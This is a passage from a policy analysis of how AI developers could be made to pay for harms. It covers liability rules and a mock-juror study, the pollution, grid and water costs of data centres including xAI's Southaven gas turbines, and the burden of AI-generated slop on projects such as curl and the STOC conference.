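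Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported the worry that strict liability could curtail open models. Suppose a free model brings its developer $10 million, gives everyone else $100 million of benefits and does $30 million of harm. Society gains $80 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $20 million and so would not release the model. Weil's general answer is that customers will pay higher prices if a model's benefits exceed its risks. That works for a company that sells subscriptions, but a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise. A subsidy for useful open models could cover the developer's loss.

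Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open models should meet the same standards as other models, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. As a compromise, the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would make a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after it releases the weights, including those involving modified versions.

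How much liability would deter open releases depends on whether investigators can identify the model involved. They would probably try hard after an attack on a power grid, but mostly not for thousands of small scams. Liability for the scams would then fall mainly on developers whose servers keep logs, so a rule that looks harsh on open models could favour them for diffuse harms.

Kahn also worries that strict liability might push developers into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm done through its customers' products may prefer to run those products itself. A start-up that sells an AI tool for managing factories, for example, could lose access to the model and have to compete with its supplier. The catastrophe bill would strengthen this incentive by exempting deployers from liability and voiding contracts that make them reimburse the developer. Developers could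 instead charge riskier customers more or require safeguards, and most customers pose little risk of a catastrophe. The product bill would reduce the problem by making deployers share the liability.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Whatever rule a legislature chooses, jurors often decide how much fault belongs to each party, and they may want to blame the AI itself. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay, so someone else has to bear its share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested who would bear it in an experiment with 199 people in the United States.

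Each participant judged two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. In 71 of the 97 answers that did so (73%), the deployer did not take on the AI's whole share. The victim but not the user took on some of it in 23 answers, the user but not the victim in 31, and both in 17. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of fault, the award would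 fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault, but a juror who scales up everyone else's share in proportion also raises the victim's. After allowing for this, the researchers found a shift in fault towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without being told that the AI could not bear any, so some of the change may come from people answering less consistently the second time.

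The experiment also tested whether jurors change their findings to get around the rules on who pays. Some participants learned, for example, that a deployer with any fault could have to pay the user's share too. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) moved across the threshold for such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who had not learned about it. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, though together they moved results slightly in the victim's favour.

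Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without encouraging juries to invent fault. That would help a victim when the user had no money, but not a victim whom the jury had wrongly blamed. The study was also limited because participants answered alone online, without hearing evidence or deliberating with other jurors. The researchers treated the developer and the deployer as one party, reasoning that companies can divide liability between themselves by contract, so the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between the two.

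### The law in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require the victim to prove carelessness. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. A business that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, but one that merely uses a defective AI system is generally not liable under the Directive.

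Under the Directive, individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property used only for professional purposes, or for professional data. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough for a claim by themselves, though victims may be able to use other laws. A person whom a chatbot made seriously ill could therefore claim, but someone who only lost time reading false articles could not. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

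The Directive partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that avoid testing. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but its own ignorance is no defence. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if it refuses.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. This would have helped with losses that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims with such claims still depend on national rules.

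### Laws and bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability, and its members disagree about what one should do. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defects. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers disclose enough about them. The professional would be responsible instead. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties called in autumn 2026 for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Senator Ed Markey's package of AI bills relies more on approval in advance. Its central proposal, according to *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills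 take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026), is federal certification of data centres before construction.

Most victims therefore depend on state law. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, although a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that Character.AI's chatbot was one. Even if other courts agree, Ramakrishnan notes, product liability would not cover a stolen model or one that a developer uses only internally, because the developer has not sold or distributed it. Free-speech law may also limit claims over a model's output.

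State legislatures are taking different approaches. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from lawsuits over disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). SB 3444 defines disaster much as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, but the institute's bill would do almost the opposite. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their fault, but only in certain discrimination cases.

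Nguyen and colleagues point to a precedent in environmental law. Nevada and Oregon generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, but both keep joint and several liability for some pollution cases, such as spills of hazardous substances. A state could add AI to those exceptions without rewriting the rest of its law. Victims would have a better chance of collecting from a deployer if the user disappeared, but they would still have to prove an injury and trace it to that deployer.

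## Can AI developers be made to pay for the power and pollution of data centres?

Harm is much easier to trace when it comes from a building with metered electricity use, such as a data centre. Data centres harm other people in four main ways. The power stations that supply them emit carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet, and other gases that harm people downwind. Data centres also draw water for cooling and need new power lines and generators, and households may pay for some of these. Some developers rent space in data centres instead of owning them, so a charge on the operator may reach those developers only through the rent.

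### What a megawatt-hour costs other people

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that about 2,800 US data centres operating in 2025 use 251 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 5% to 6% of the national total. Generating that electricity does about $25 billion of damage a year (range $10 billion to $33 billion). Muller attributes $3.7 billion of this to AI, based on an estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use.

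Muller started with the power that each data centre's computers draw, added the overhead for cooling and assumed that the centre runs at 55% of capacity. A centre with 100 megawatts of computers and 30% overhead would use

100 × 1.3 × 8,760 hours × 0.55 ≈ 626,000 megawatt-hours a year

Muller multiplied each centre's total electricity use by the average emissions per megawatt-hour in its region of the grid, and priced carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne. For other pollutants, Muller used a model to estimate how much they raise fine-particle levels in each county and how many early deaths result, and valued each death at about $10 million.

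Dividing $24.6 billion of damage by 251 million megawatt-hours gives $98 per megawatt-hour, of which about $80 is from carbon and $18 from local air pollution. A corrective charge at that rate would add 73% to the average commercial electricity price of $134. The charge would fall to $39 if carbon does only $50 of damage a tonne, and rise to $122 if fine particles are deadlier than in Muller's main estimate. The $33 billion at the top of Muller's range comes from assuming that data centres use more electricity, not that each megawatt-hour does more harm, so it does not imply a higher charge.

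| State | Damage per megawatt-hour | Average commercial price |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | $152 | $110 |
| Nebraska | $140 | $88 |
| Ohio | $129 | $116 |
| Virginia | $92 | $95 |
| Texas | $89 | $86 |
| Oregon | $66 | $106 |

A flat national charge of $100 would be about a third too low in Iowa and half too high in Oregon.

The main weakness of these figures is that they use average emissions. The average counts nuclear, wind and hydroelectric plants, most of which would run with or without a new data centre. When a new data centre switches on, the plants that increase their output usually burn gas or coal. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) therefore recommends judging new demand by marginal emissions, meaning those from the extra electricity. At $190 a tonne, its figures work out at about $76 of climate damage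 per megawatt-hour from gas and $180 from coal. Muller's national average of $80 is close to the gas figure, so the choice of measure matters little nationally if gas supplies the extra power. It matters more in Oregon, where the average is only $58. Neither measure captures how a data centre that runs for 20 years influences which plants companies build.

Muller also left out water, noise and non-fatal illnesses, and treated data centres that run their own generators as if they used ordinary grid power.

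The charge would probably not stop many developers from building. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (cited in Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). One megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so a charge of $100 per megawatt-hour would cost at most $876,000, or 7% to 9% of that revenue. The charge would do more good by changing how companies generate the power.

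### Carbon: charge for emissions, not for electricity

Virginia's legislature has approved apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already meter it. But a flat tax per megawatt-hour would charge a data centre as much for wind power as for coal power. It would give the data centre no reason to switch to cleaner power, just as the cement tax in the first section gave the factory no reason to fit a filter.

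A charge of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide would come to about $76 per megawatt-hour for electricity from gas and almost nothing for wind power. A data centre operator would then be willing to pay up to about $76 more per megawatt-hour for clean power. Buying clean power helps the climate only if the supply is new. If a data centre buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers may use more gas. Charging every power station for its emissions avoids this problem, because whoever uses the gas pays.

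The European Union, California and a group of northeastern US states already charge for carbon emissions by requiring power stations to hold tradable permits. Permit prices have generally been well below the estimated climate damage of $190 a tonne, so data centres there pay for only part of the damage.

Where power stations already buy carbon permits, a separate tax on data centres would charge twice for some of the carbon. Muller's figures don't subtract what power stations already pay for permits. If permits cost $30 a tonne and a megawatt-hour releases 0.42 tonnes, the electricity price already includes about $13 of the $80 in climate damage, so the extra charge should be about $67.

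Subtracting the permit price does not fully solve the problem where permits cap total emissions. If a tax makes data centres use less power, the power stations that supply them need fewer permits and can sell the spare ones to other polluters, so total emissions may stay the same. Lowering the cap would be better there. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* recommends taxing only the costs that existing taxes miss, such as the effect on local water and electricity bills.

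### The gas turbines outside Memphis

The Clean Air Act already covers much of the local air pollution from power generation. A large new source generally needs a permit that limits its emissions, and if regulators do not enforce the rules, people affected can sue. They have to show that the pollution affects them, but not that it caused anyone's asthma, so they avoid the problem of proving causation that defeated the patients in the cancer town.

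A power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, is a test of how well this works. It supplies Colossus 2, a data centre just across the state line in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot, Grok. The grid could not supply enough power soon enough, so xAI, now part of SpaceX, began bringing in gas turbines on trailers in August 2025. Mississippi's regulator had told the company it did not need air permits because the turbines were mobile and each would stay for less than 12 months. By July 2026 there were 69 turbines, which together could generate about 1,775 megawatts.

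Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite readings to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, within 5 kilometres of the turbines. They then subtracted the levels measured at similar places 10 to 20 kilometres away. Comparing April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years, they found an increase of about half the earlier level. In a separate comparison of 656 US urban locations using a second satellite, Southaven's increase was the most unusual in any year since 2020.

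Several details suggest that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as xAI added turbines without catalytic controls, which remove most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and it extended downwind. Two other power stations nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The nearest official monitor that has recently measured the gas is 25 kilometres away.

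Estimates of the deaths are less certain. Qiang and colleagues estimated that the plant emits nitrogen oxides at a rate of about 1,900 tonnes a year and used an air-quality model to work out the effect on fine particles. The model gives about 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million, and using a newer estimate of how deadly the particles are nearly doubles that. They did not count childhood asthma, ozone or soot emitted directly by the turbines. When they included soot and sulphur dioxide in a comparison with grid power, the plant and the grid did about the same damage per megawatt-hour, because much of the grid's damage comes from coal.

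About 98% of the plant's nitrogen oxides come from turbines without catalytic controls. Fitting controls to all of them would prevent about 88% of the deaths, but on a new turbine the benefits would take about 9 to 10 years to cover the cost. Controls therefore seem too expensive under rules that count only one or two years of operation at one site, even though the same turbine may run elsewhere for decades. Over 30 years, the benefits are about 1.5 to 1.6 times the cost.

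The state border makes the problem worse because, in the model, 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi. If the state counted only harm to its own residents, the benefits of pollution controls over 30 years would be less than a third of their cost. The plant does about $26,000 of damage per tonne of nitrogen oxides, while controls cost about $13,100 to $14,300 per tonne removed over 30 years. A charge of $26,000 per tonne that applied wherever a turbine ran would make controls worth buying. If the charge covered only Mississippi's 18% share of the harm, it would be about $4,700, and the owner would save money by paying it and continuing to pollute. Qiang and colleagues propose emission standards that follow each turbine from site to site, which would solve the same problem without a charge.

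### The NAACP's lawsuit

The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026 over at least 27 gas turbines in Mississippi. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. In May it also asked the court to shut the plant down. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*, the group told the court that its members were losing sleep and spending less time in their gardens.

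In June the Justice Department took xAI's side and asked the court to end the case. It argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security, since the Pentagon uses Grok. The judge refused to end the case on 19 October because the Clean Air Act does not let the government dismiss a citizen's suit on its own authority, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice is one of the groups representing the NAACP.

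On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's attempt to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that xAI could not rely on the state regulator's opinion to the contrary. The case can proceed, but she did not order xAI to pay anything or install controls.

An order to install pollution controls may matter more than the penalties. A single violation lasting a year could cost up to $45 million, close to the $49 million of damage that Qiang and colleagues estimated. But on Cleanview's figures, a data centre using 1,000 megawatts could earn at least $10 billion in that time. Penalties in such suits go mainly to the federal government, so residents would gain cleaner air but little or no compensation. Ireland reported in *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit* that some residents have filed a separate class action over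 the noise.

Permits can limit turbine pollution when regulators require them. A 2025 permit for xAI's first Memphis data centre requires catalytic controls on 15 turbines of a type that also runs in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's current agreement with xAI lets most of the Southaven turbines without controls stay until dates between March and July 2027, while permission for those with controls ends in December 2026. Unless the state changes the dates, the turbines that remain in January 2027 will emit more per megawatt-hour than those running in December.

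### Do data centres raise household bills?

A utility usually recovers the cost of power lines and generators from its customers over many years, and regulators decide how to divide that cost among them. A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so its fixed costs average $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours a year. If the utility has enough spare capacity, the average falls to $83. If it has to spend another $400 million a year on new plants and lines, the average rises to $117. Other customers' bills stay the same if the new spending is $200 million a year.

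There is evidence of both effects. A 2025 study led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average inflation-adjusted electricity prices had tended to fall in recent years in states where demand grew. Much of the rise elsewhere came from replacing old equipment and repairing storm or wildfire damage. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in December 2024 that data centres were paying their fair share under existing rates, but warned that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

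More recent evidence from the eastern grid points to higher bills. AEP Ohio, a utility near Columbus, said bills would rise by about $27 a month from June 2025, partly because of data centres. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Ohio and Virginia, holds capacity auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one year's auction to existing and expected data centres.

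These findings are compatible if the spare capacity that kept bills low is running out. They do not show that data centres have raised bills everywhere. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites reports that prices rose 267% in five years, but that figure is for wholesale prices at certain places and starts from 2020, when the pandemic had made power unusually cheap.

Also, part of the $9.3 billion is not an externality in the economist's sense. When a data centre bids up the price of power, households lose money but the owners of existing power stations gain it. A regulator may still want to protect households, but a corrective charge should not count this transfer as damage. The cost of a new line that only a data centre needs is different, because building it uses steel and labour.

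### Making large users pay for what they reserve

Ohio's regulators have adopted a tariff for this second kind of cost. A tariff is a utility's official schedule of prices and terms. For up to 12 years, large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines for a data centre that reserves 500 megawatts and then uses only 200. If the data centre paid in proportion to its use, it would cover $240 million and other customers would pay $360 million. With the 85% minimum, it would pay $510 million.

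The tariff also requires operators to prove they can meet these obligations and to pay a fee if they cancel. This works like the bonds that Texas demands from oil drillers. AEP Ohio said requests from data centres fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000 after the change, which suggests that many had been speculative. The main gap is that power lines can last 40 years or more, so other customers could still have to pay for them if the data centre closes after 12 years.

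Virginia's regulators have approved a similar minimum payment for very large users from 2027, with 14-year contracts. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts large data centres in their own customer class, so that regulators can charge them for the costs they create.

Voluntary promises offer less protection. Officials at the utility Entergy have backed away from assurances that customers would not pay for the power supply to a huge data centre in Louisiana, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026).

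### Water on the hottest day

Data centres use a small share of US water over a year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2030 they could withdraw 0.6% to 1.1% of what US public water systems supply. But many cool their computers by evaporating water, and they need the most water during heatwaves, when everybody else is using more too. A data centre often uses six times its daily average on its busiest day, and the water system has to be big enough to supply that.

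Han and colleagues estimate that data centres will need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they keep using water at the 2024 rate. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day on average. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, or roughly $10 to $40 for each gallon a day. If efficiency improves by 10% a year, the need falls to between 227 million and 604 million gallons a day.

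It is therefore best to charge data centres for the peak capacity they need rather than for the gallons they use over the year. Suppose a data centre uses 1 million gallons on an average day and 6 million on its busiest. Charging for average use would raise $10 million to $40 million, but a system that can supply the busiest day costs $60 million to $240 million. Many states already require large users to pay their share of expanding the system. The cost can be well above the national estimate of $10 to $40 per gallon of daily capacity. In Wisconsin, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million, or over $80 per gallon of daily capacity.

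A high water charge can also increase pollution, because an operator could avoid it by cooling with air, which takes more electricity. For one company's planned sites in Louisiana, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% when the grid is under most strain. Regulators should therefore set water and power charges together. They also need figures for peak use, which data centre operators rarely publish.

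### Would firms move, and why single out AI?

If Virginia charged $100 per megawatt-hour, the price of commercial power there would roughly double, and a developer could train its next model in another state. Muller suggests that cheap electricity already influences where companies build. Each megawatt-hour that moved from Virginia to Iowa would do $60 more damage, while one that moved to Oregon would do $26 less. A national charge based on each region's emissions would encourage companies to build where their power does less damage, although they could still build abroad.

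Congress could pass such a tax with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, a procedure for fiscal bills that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement. State tariffs for power lines carry less risk of driving firms away, because they reflect a cost that any other utility would also face. Developers are also in a hurry, and those that can't get grid power in time, as when xAI chose turbines, may care more about a quick connection than a cheap one.

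The case for singling out AI is weak when the harm is pollution, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from training a chatbot or making aluminium. In Muller's data, 121 cryptocurrency mines caused a quarter of all damage from data centres, more than the 15% attributed to AI. A tax on AI alone would miss the mines, and somebody would have to decide which electricity counts as AI-related. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* asks whether the power behind a search engine counts if the results later help to train a model.

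Size is a better reason to treat data centres differently. A single campus can use as much power as a city, and its owner can cancel the project after the utility has started building to supply it. Rules for very large users address this without having to define AI, and they also apply to a steelworks of the same size.

If AI's benefits far exceed these costs, that is a good argument against banning data centres, but not against charging them for the damage. Muller calculated that if AI raises US output by 0.5%, the pollution from its electricity would cost only 2.4% of the gain. With benefits that large, developers and their customers could afford the charge, and it would still give them a reason to use cleaner power.

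### How the tools do on the five tests

| Test | Charge on carbon emissions | Clean Air Act permits and suits | Minimum payments for grid capacity | Charges for peak water capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Good for tonnes, disputed for price | Good if regulators require monitoring | Good, from utility accounts | Good if operators report peak use |
| Tracing | To each power station | To each power plant | To the customer that reserved capacity | To the customer that reserved capacity |
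| Claimant | Government | Regulators, or neighbours if they fail to act | Utility | Water utility |
| Ability to pay | Good for most power companies | Good for large developers | Good with deposits and exit fees | Good if the operator pays before building |
| Legal authority | Strong for Congress, more limited for states | Strong, but with exemptions | Strong for state regulators | Strong in many states |
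| Verdict | Would work, but prices are too low | Works, but slowly | Works best | Works if based on the peak |

Minimum payments do best because the utility knows what it spent and which customer asked for it. But they do not cover pollution, and carbon accounts for about four-fifths of the damage Muller measured. A carbon charge would pass every test if Congress adopted one. States have less freedom to act, as New York's climate superfund case showed.

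Clean Air Act suits can make a developer cut its pollution, but the first turbines had been in Southaven for more than a year when Judge Brown ruled on the exemption. Requiring pollution controls before a turbine starts would protect residents sooner than any later penalty.

A flat tax on AI's electricity is the weakest of these options. It would raise money from large companies that can afford it, but it would tax clean and dirty power at the same rate. It would also depend on a definition of AI that developers would have a strong incentive to dispute.

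## Can AI developers be made to pay for slop?

Nobody can meter slop the way a utility meters a data centre's electricity, because somebody has to read a page to find out that it is junk. Much of the harm from slop is the time people spend on that reading. A person with a chatbot can produce a plausible article, bug report or research paper in minutes, but a stranger may need hours to establish that it is worthless, and the sender usually pays nothing for that time.

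### Who loses the time

In September 2025 the coaching firm BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab published a survey of 1,150 US workers. About 40% said they had received AI-generated work in the previous month that looked finished but was of little use. They said each case took nearly two hours to sort out, and the researchers put the cost at $186 a month per affected worker. The figures rely on people's memories. Slop sent between coworkers is the easiest kind to control, because one employer pays both the worker who sends it and the worker who redoes it, and can tell the first to stop.

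Viewers and readers have less protection. In late 2025 the video company Kapwing examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country and found 278 that posted only slop. It estimated that they earned $117 million a year from advertising. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to other channels, so it is partly a transfer, like the higher power prices households pay to generators. The loss to society is the viewers' time and the better videos that nobody made, and there is no good figure for either.

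The best measurements come from people who have to read whatever arrives, because they count submissions and know how long each one takes.

### An open-source project that stopped paying for bugs

The free program curl transfers data over the internet, and most phones, cars and servers contain a copy. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people more than $100,000 for finding 87 security flaws. Then people began to send in reports of flaws that chatbots had invented. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025.

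Stenberg also wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. That is at least 1.5 hours of work per report, so the team spent at least 10 hours on reports for each real flaw when 15% were real, and at least 30 hours when 5% were. Even a 5% chance of $1,150 was worth about $57 to the sender, which is good pay for a few minutes' work with a chatbot.

LWN, a news site about Linux, reported that he tried several remedies. A form asking whether the sender had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026 the project received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, and it ended the bounty.

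By April the slop had gone. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that nearly all showed signs of AI, and that 15% to 16% described real flaws. Ending the payments may have driven some people away. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

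The workload kept growing, and by mid-2026 the project was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. An accurate report can take the team more work than a fake one, because they have to write and publish a fix, but the fix makes everyone who uses curl safer.

### A conference with twice as many papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers. If three members of its 99-person committee read each paper, the average member's load rises from 24 papers to about 50. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grew even faster, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

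Many of the extra papers may be good. STOC's organisers expect more mediocre work, but they also describe people using AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. A correct proof that none of its authors can explain is not exactly slop, but it still takes up reviewers' time.

STOC now limits each author to five papers, publishes every submission under its authors' names and requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its video misses the deadline. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video works like a fee, except that it takes authors' time instead of money. It is easy to make for someone who understands the paper and hard for someone who does not, though the requirement may also penalise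 a good mathematician who speaks badly.

The cap did not keep the total number of papers down, because it limits how many each person can send but not how many people send them. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to say how the quality of the papers has changed.

### How much of the web is slop?

Estimates for the whole web are much rougher. In October 2025 the marketing firm Graphite reported that about half of new English-language articles were mostly AI-written. The search-marketing company Ahrefs found AI text in 74% of pages that were new in April 2025, but judged only 2.5% to be entirely AI-written. Both can be right, because a page written by a person and edited by a chatbot counts towards Ahrefs' 74% but probably not towards Graphite's half. Neither company measured quality, so these figures don't show how much of the web is slop.

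The samples differ too. Graphite drew 65,000 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many news publishers block, so its sample probably contained too little professional journalism. Ahrefs took one page from each of 900,000 sites, which gives a personal blog the same weight as a site that posts thousands of pages a day. Counts of published pages are also a poor guide to what people see. Graphite found that 86% of the articles in Google's search results were human-written. The music service Deezer said in November 2025 that more than a third of the tracks it received each day were AI-generated, but those tracks attracted about 0.5% of plays.

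Detectors add errors of their own. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles written before ChatGPT existed and missed 0.6% of those that Graphite had generated as a test. If AI wrote 10% of articles, such a detector would report

0.10 × 99.4% + 0.90 × 4.2% ≈ 13.7%

which is more than a third too high. When AI writes half of the articles, false alarms matter less and the reported figure is 51.8%. But people often edit what a chatbot writes. If the detector missed 30% of edited AI articles, a true share of 50% would appear as about 37%.

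### Why cheap junk displaces better work

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents an economic model in which producers can make careful work or junk. A single platform decides what to promote and what to remove, and keeps part of the advertising revenue. Readers can spend effort checking what they read. The central assumption is that AI can replace skilled workers in making junk but can only assist them in making careful work.

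For a producer of average efficiency, one item costs

c = [δ^σ r^(1−σ) + (1−δ)^σ w^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where r is the price of AI, w is the wage, δ is how heavily production relies on AI, and σ is how easily AI can replace workers. In their simulation Zhang and Zhang set σ at 1.5 for junk and 0.75 for careful work, δ at 0.65 and 0.35, and the wage at 8. Halving the price of AI then has very different effects:

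| | Junk | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per item when AI costs 1 | 2.80 | 7.82 |
| Cost per item when AI costs 0.5 | 1.51 | 6.56 |
| Fall in cost | 46% | 16% |

In the simulation, an item earns 4 in advertising, of which the producer keeps 3 if the platform neither promotes nor demotes it. As AI gets cheaper, the profit on junk rises from 0.20 to 1.49, while careful work still loses money unless the platform promotes it or the producer is unusually efficient. Producers who can make either therefore have a strong reason to switch to junk. This result depends on the chosen numbers, because the values of σ alone do not ensure that cheaper AI helps junk more than careful work. AI must also be cheap enough compared with labour.

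Zhang and Zhang identify three market failures. Producers ignore the harm that junk does to readers and to trust. The platform may promote too much junk and remove too little because junk attracts attention. Readers check too little, because part of the benefit of checking goes to other readers.

The four parts of their pollution index are junk's share of what people see, the loss of welfare, the decline of trust, and how far AI generators are ahead of detectors. The first part corrects for the difference between what producers publish and what people see. Suppose a platform has 100 careful items and 100 junk items, removes half the junk, and shows each remaining junk item three times as often as each careful one. Junk is then 150/250, or 60%, of what people see, although it is a third of the items left.

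One proposal combines a tax on junk equal to the harm it causes, compulsory records of where content came from, and a legal duty on platforms to consider users' welfare. The tax would rise automatically when the index was above its target.

The simulation gives these policies only weak support. Combining policies raised welfare by 2.3%, from 78.05 to 79.82, while the tax alone raised it by 0.8%. Zhang and Zhang give no margin of error for these gains. The simulation also did not test a tax on junk alone, because its tax reduced every producer's share of the revenue. Under the combined policy, junk's share of attention fell only from 77% to 75%, and trust declined. The index correlated closely with welfare (−0.84), but partly because lost welfare is one of its components.

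Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they chose the model's parameters instead of estimating them from real platforms, so the model is more useful for explaining why junk can crowd out better work than for setting a tax rate. Its central assumption also looks less safe because the reports sent to curl got better after AI improved.

### Could anyone send developers the bill?

Strict liability would not help most people harmed by slop, because they have lost only time. The maintainers of curl come closest to having cleanup costs, since they could log the hours they spend on slop reports. They would still have to decide whom to charge. The person who sent the report is the obvious choice but may be anonymous and on another continent. The AI developer, like Shell at Arvin, only sold a useful product. Joint and several liability would be worse, because it could make one developer pay for slop from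 every other developer's models.

Once somebody had proved the total damages, a court could divide them among developers by market share. Those shares may become easier to calculate as developers start to watermark their text. A website could test 1,000 junk articles it had removed and find one developer's watermark in 400, another's in 100 and none in the rest. The first developer would owe four times as much as the second. But a third developer's model might have written most of the other 500, and if its watermark was too weak to detect, that developer would owe nothing. The rule would therefore reward developers for using weak watermarks.

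An ambient charge, which bills every developer according to the total amount of slop, has a similar flaw. If officials used a detector to measure slop, developers could cut their bills by making AI text harder to detect without improving it. Developers would also struggle to reduce the actual amount of slop, because the same product description may be useful on one shop's website and junk on 10,000 copies of that site.

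A levy paid into a fund avoids most of these problems because nobody has to trace anything. Suppose AI developers had combined revenue of $100 billion. A levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million, enough to pay maintainers and reviewers for a million hours at $50 an hour. But like the flat fees on fuel tanks, the levy would give developers little reason to change what they do. It would suit curl better than a penalty, since the team's main problem now is that it receives more useful reports than it has the staff to handle.

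### Treating AI text like packaging

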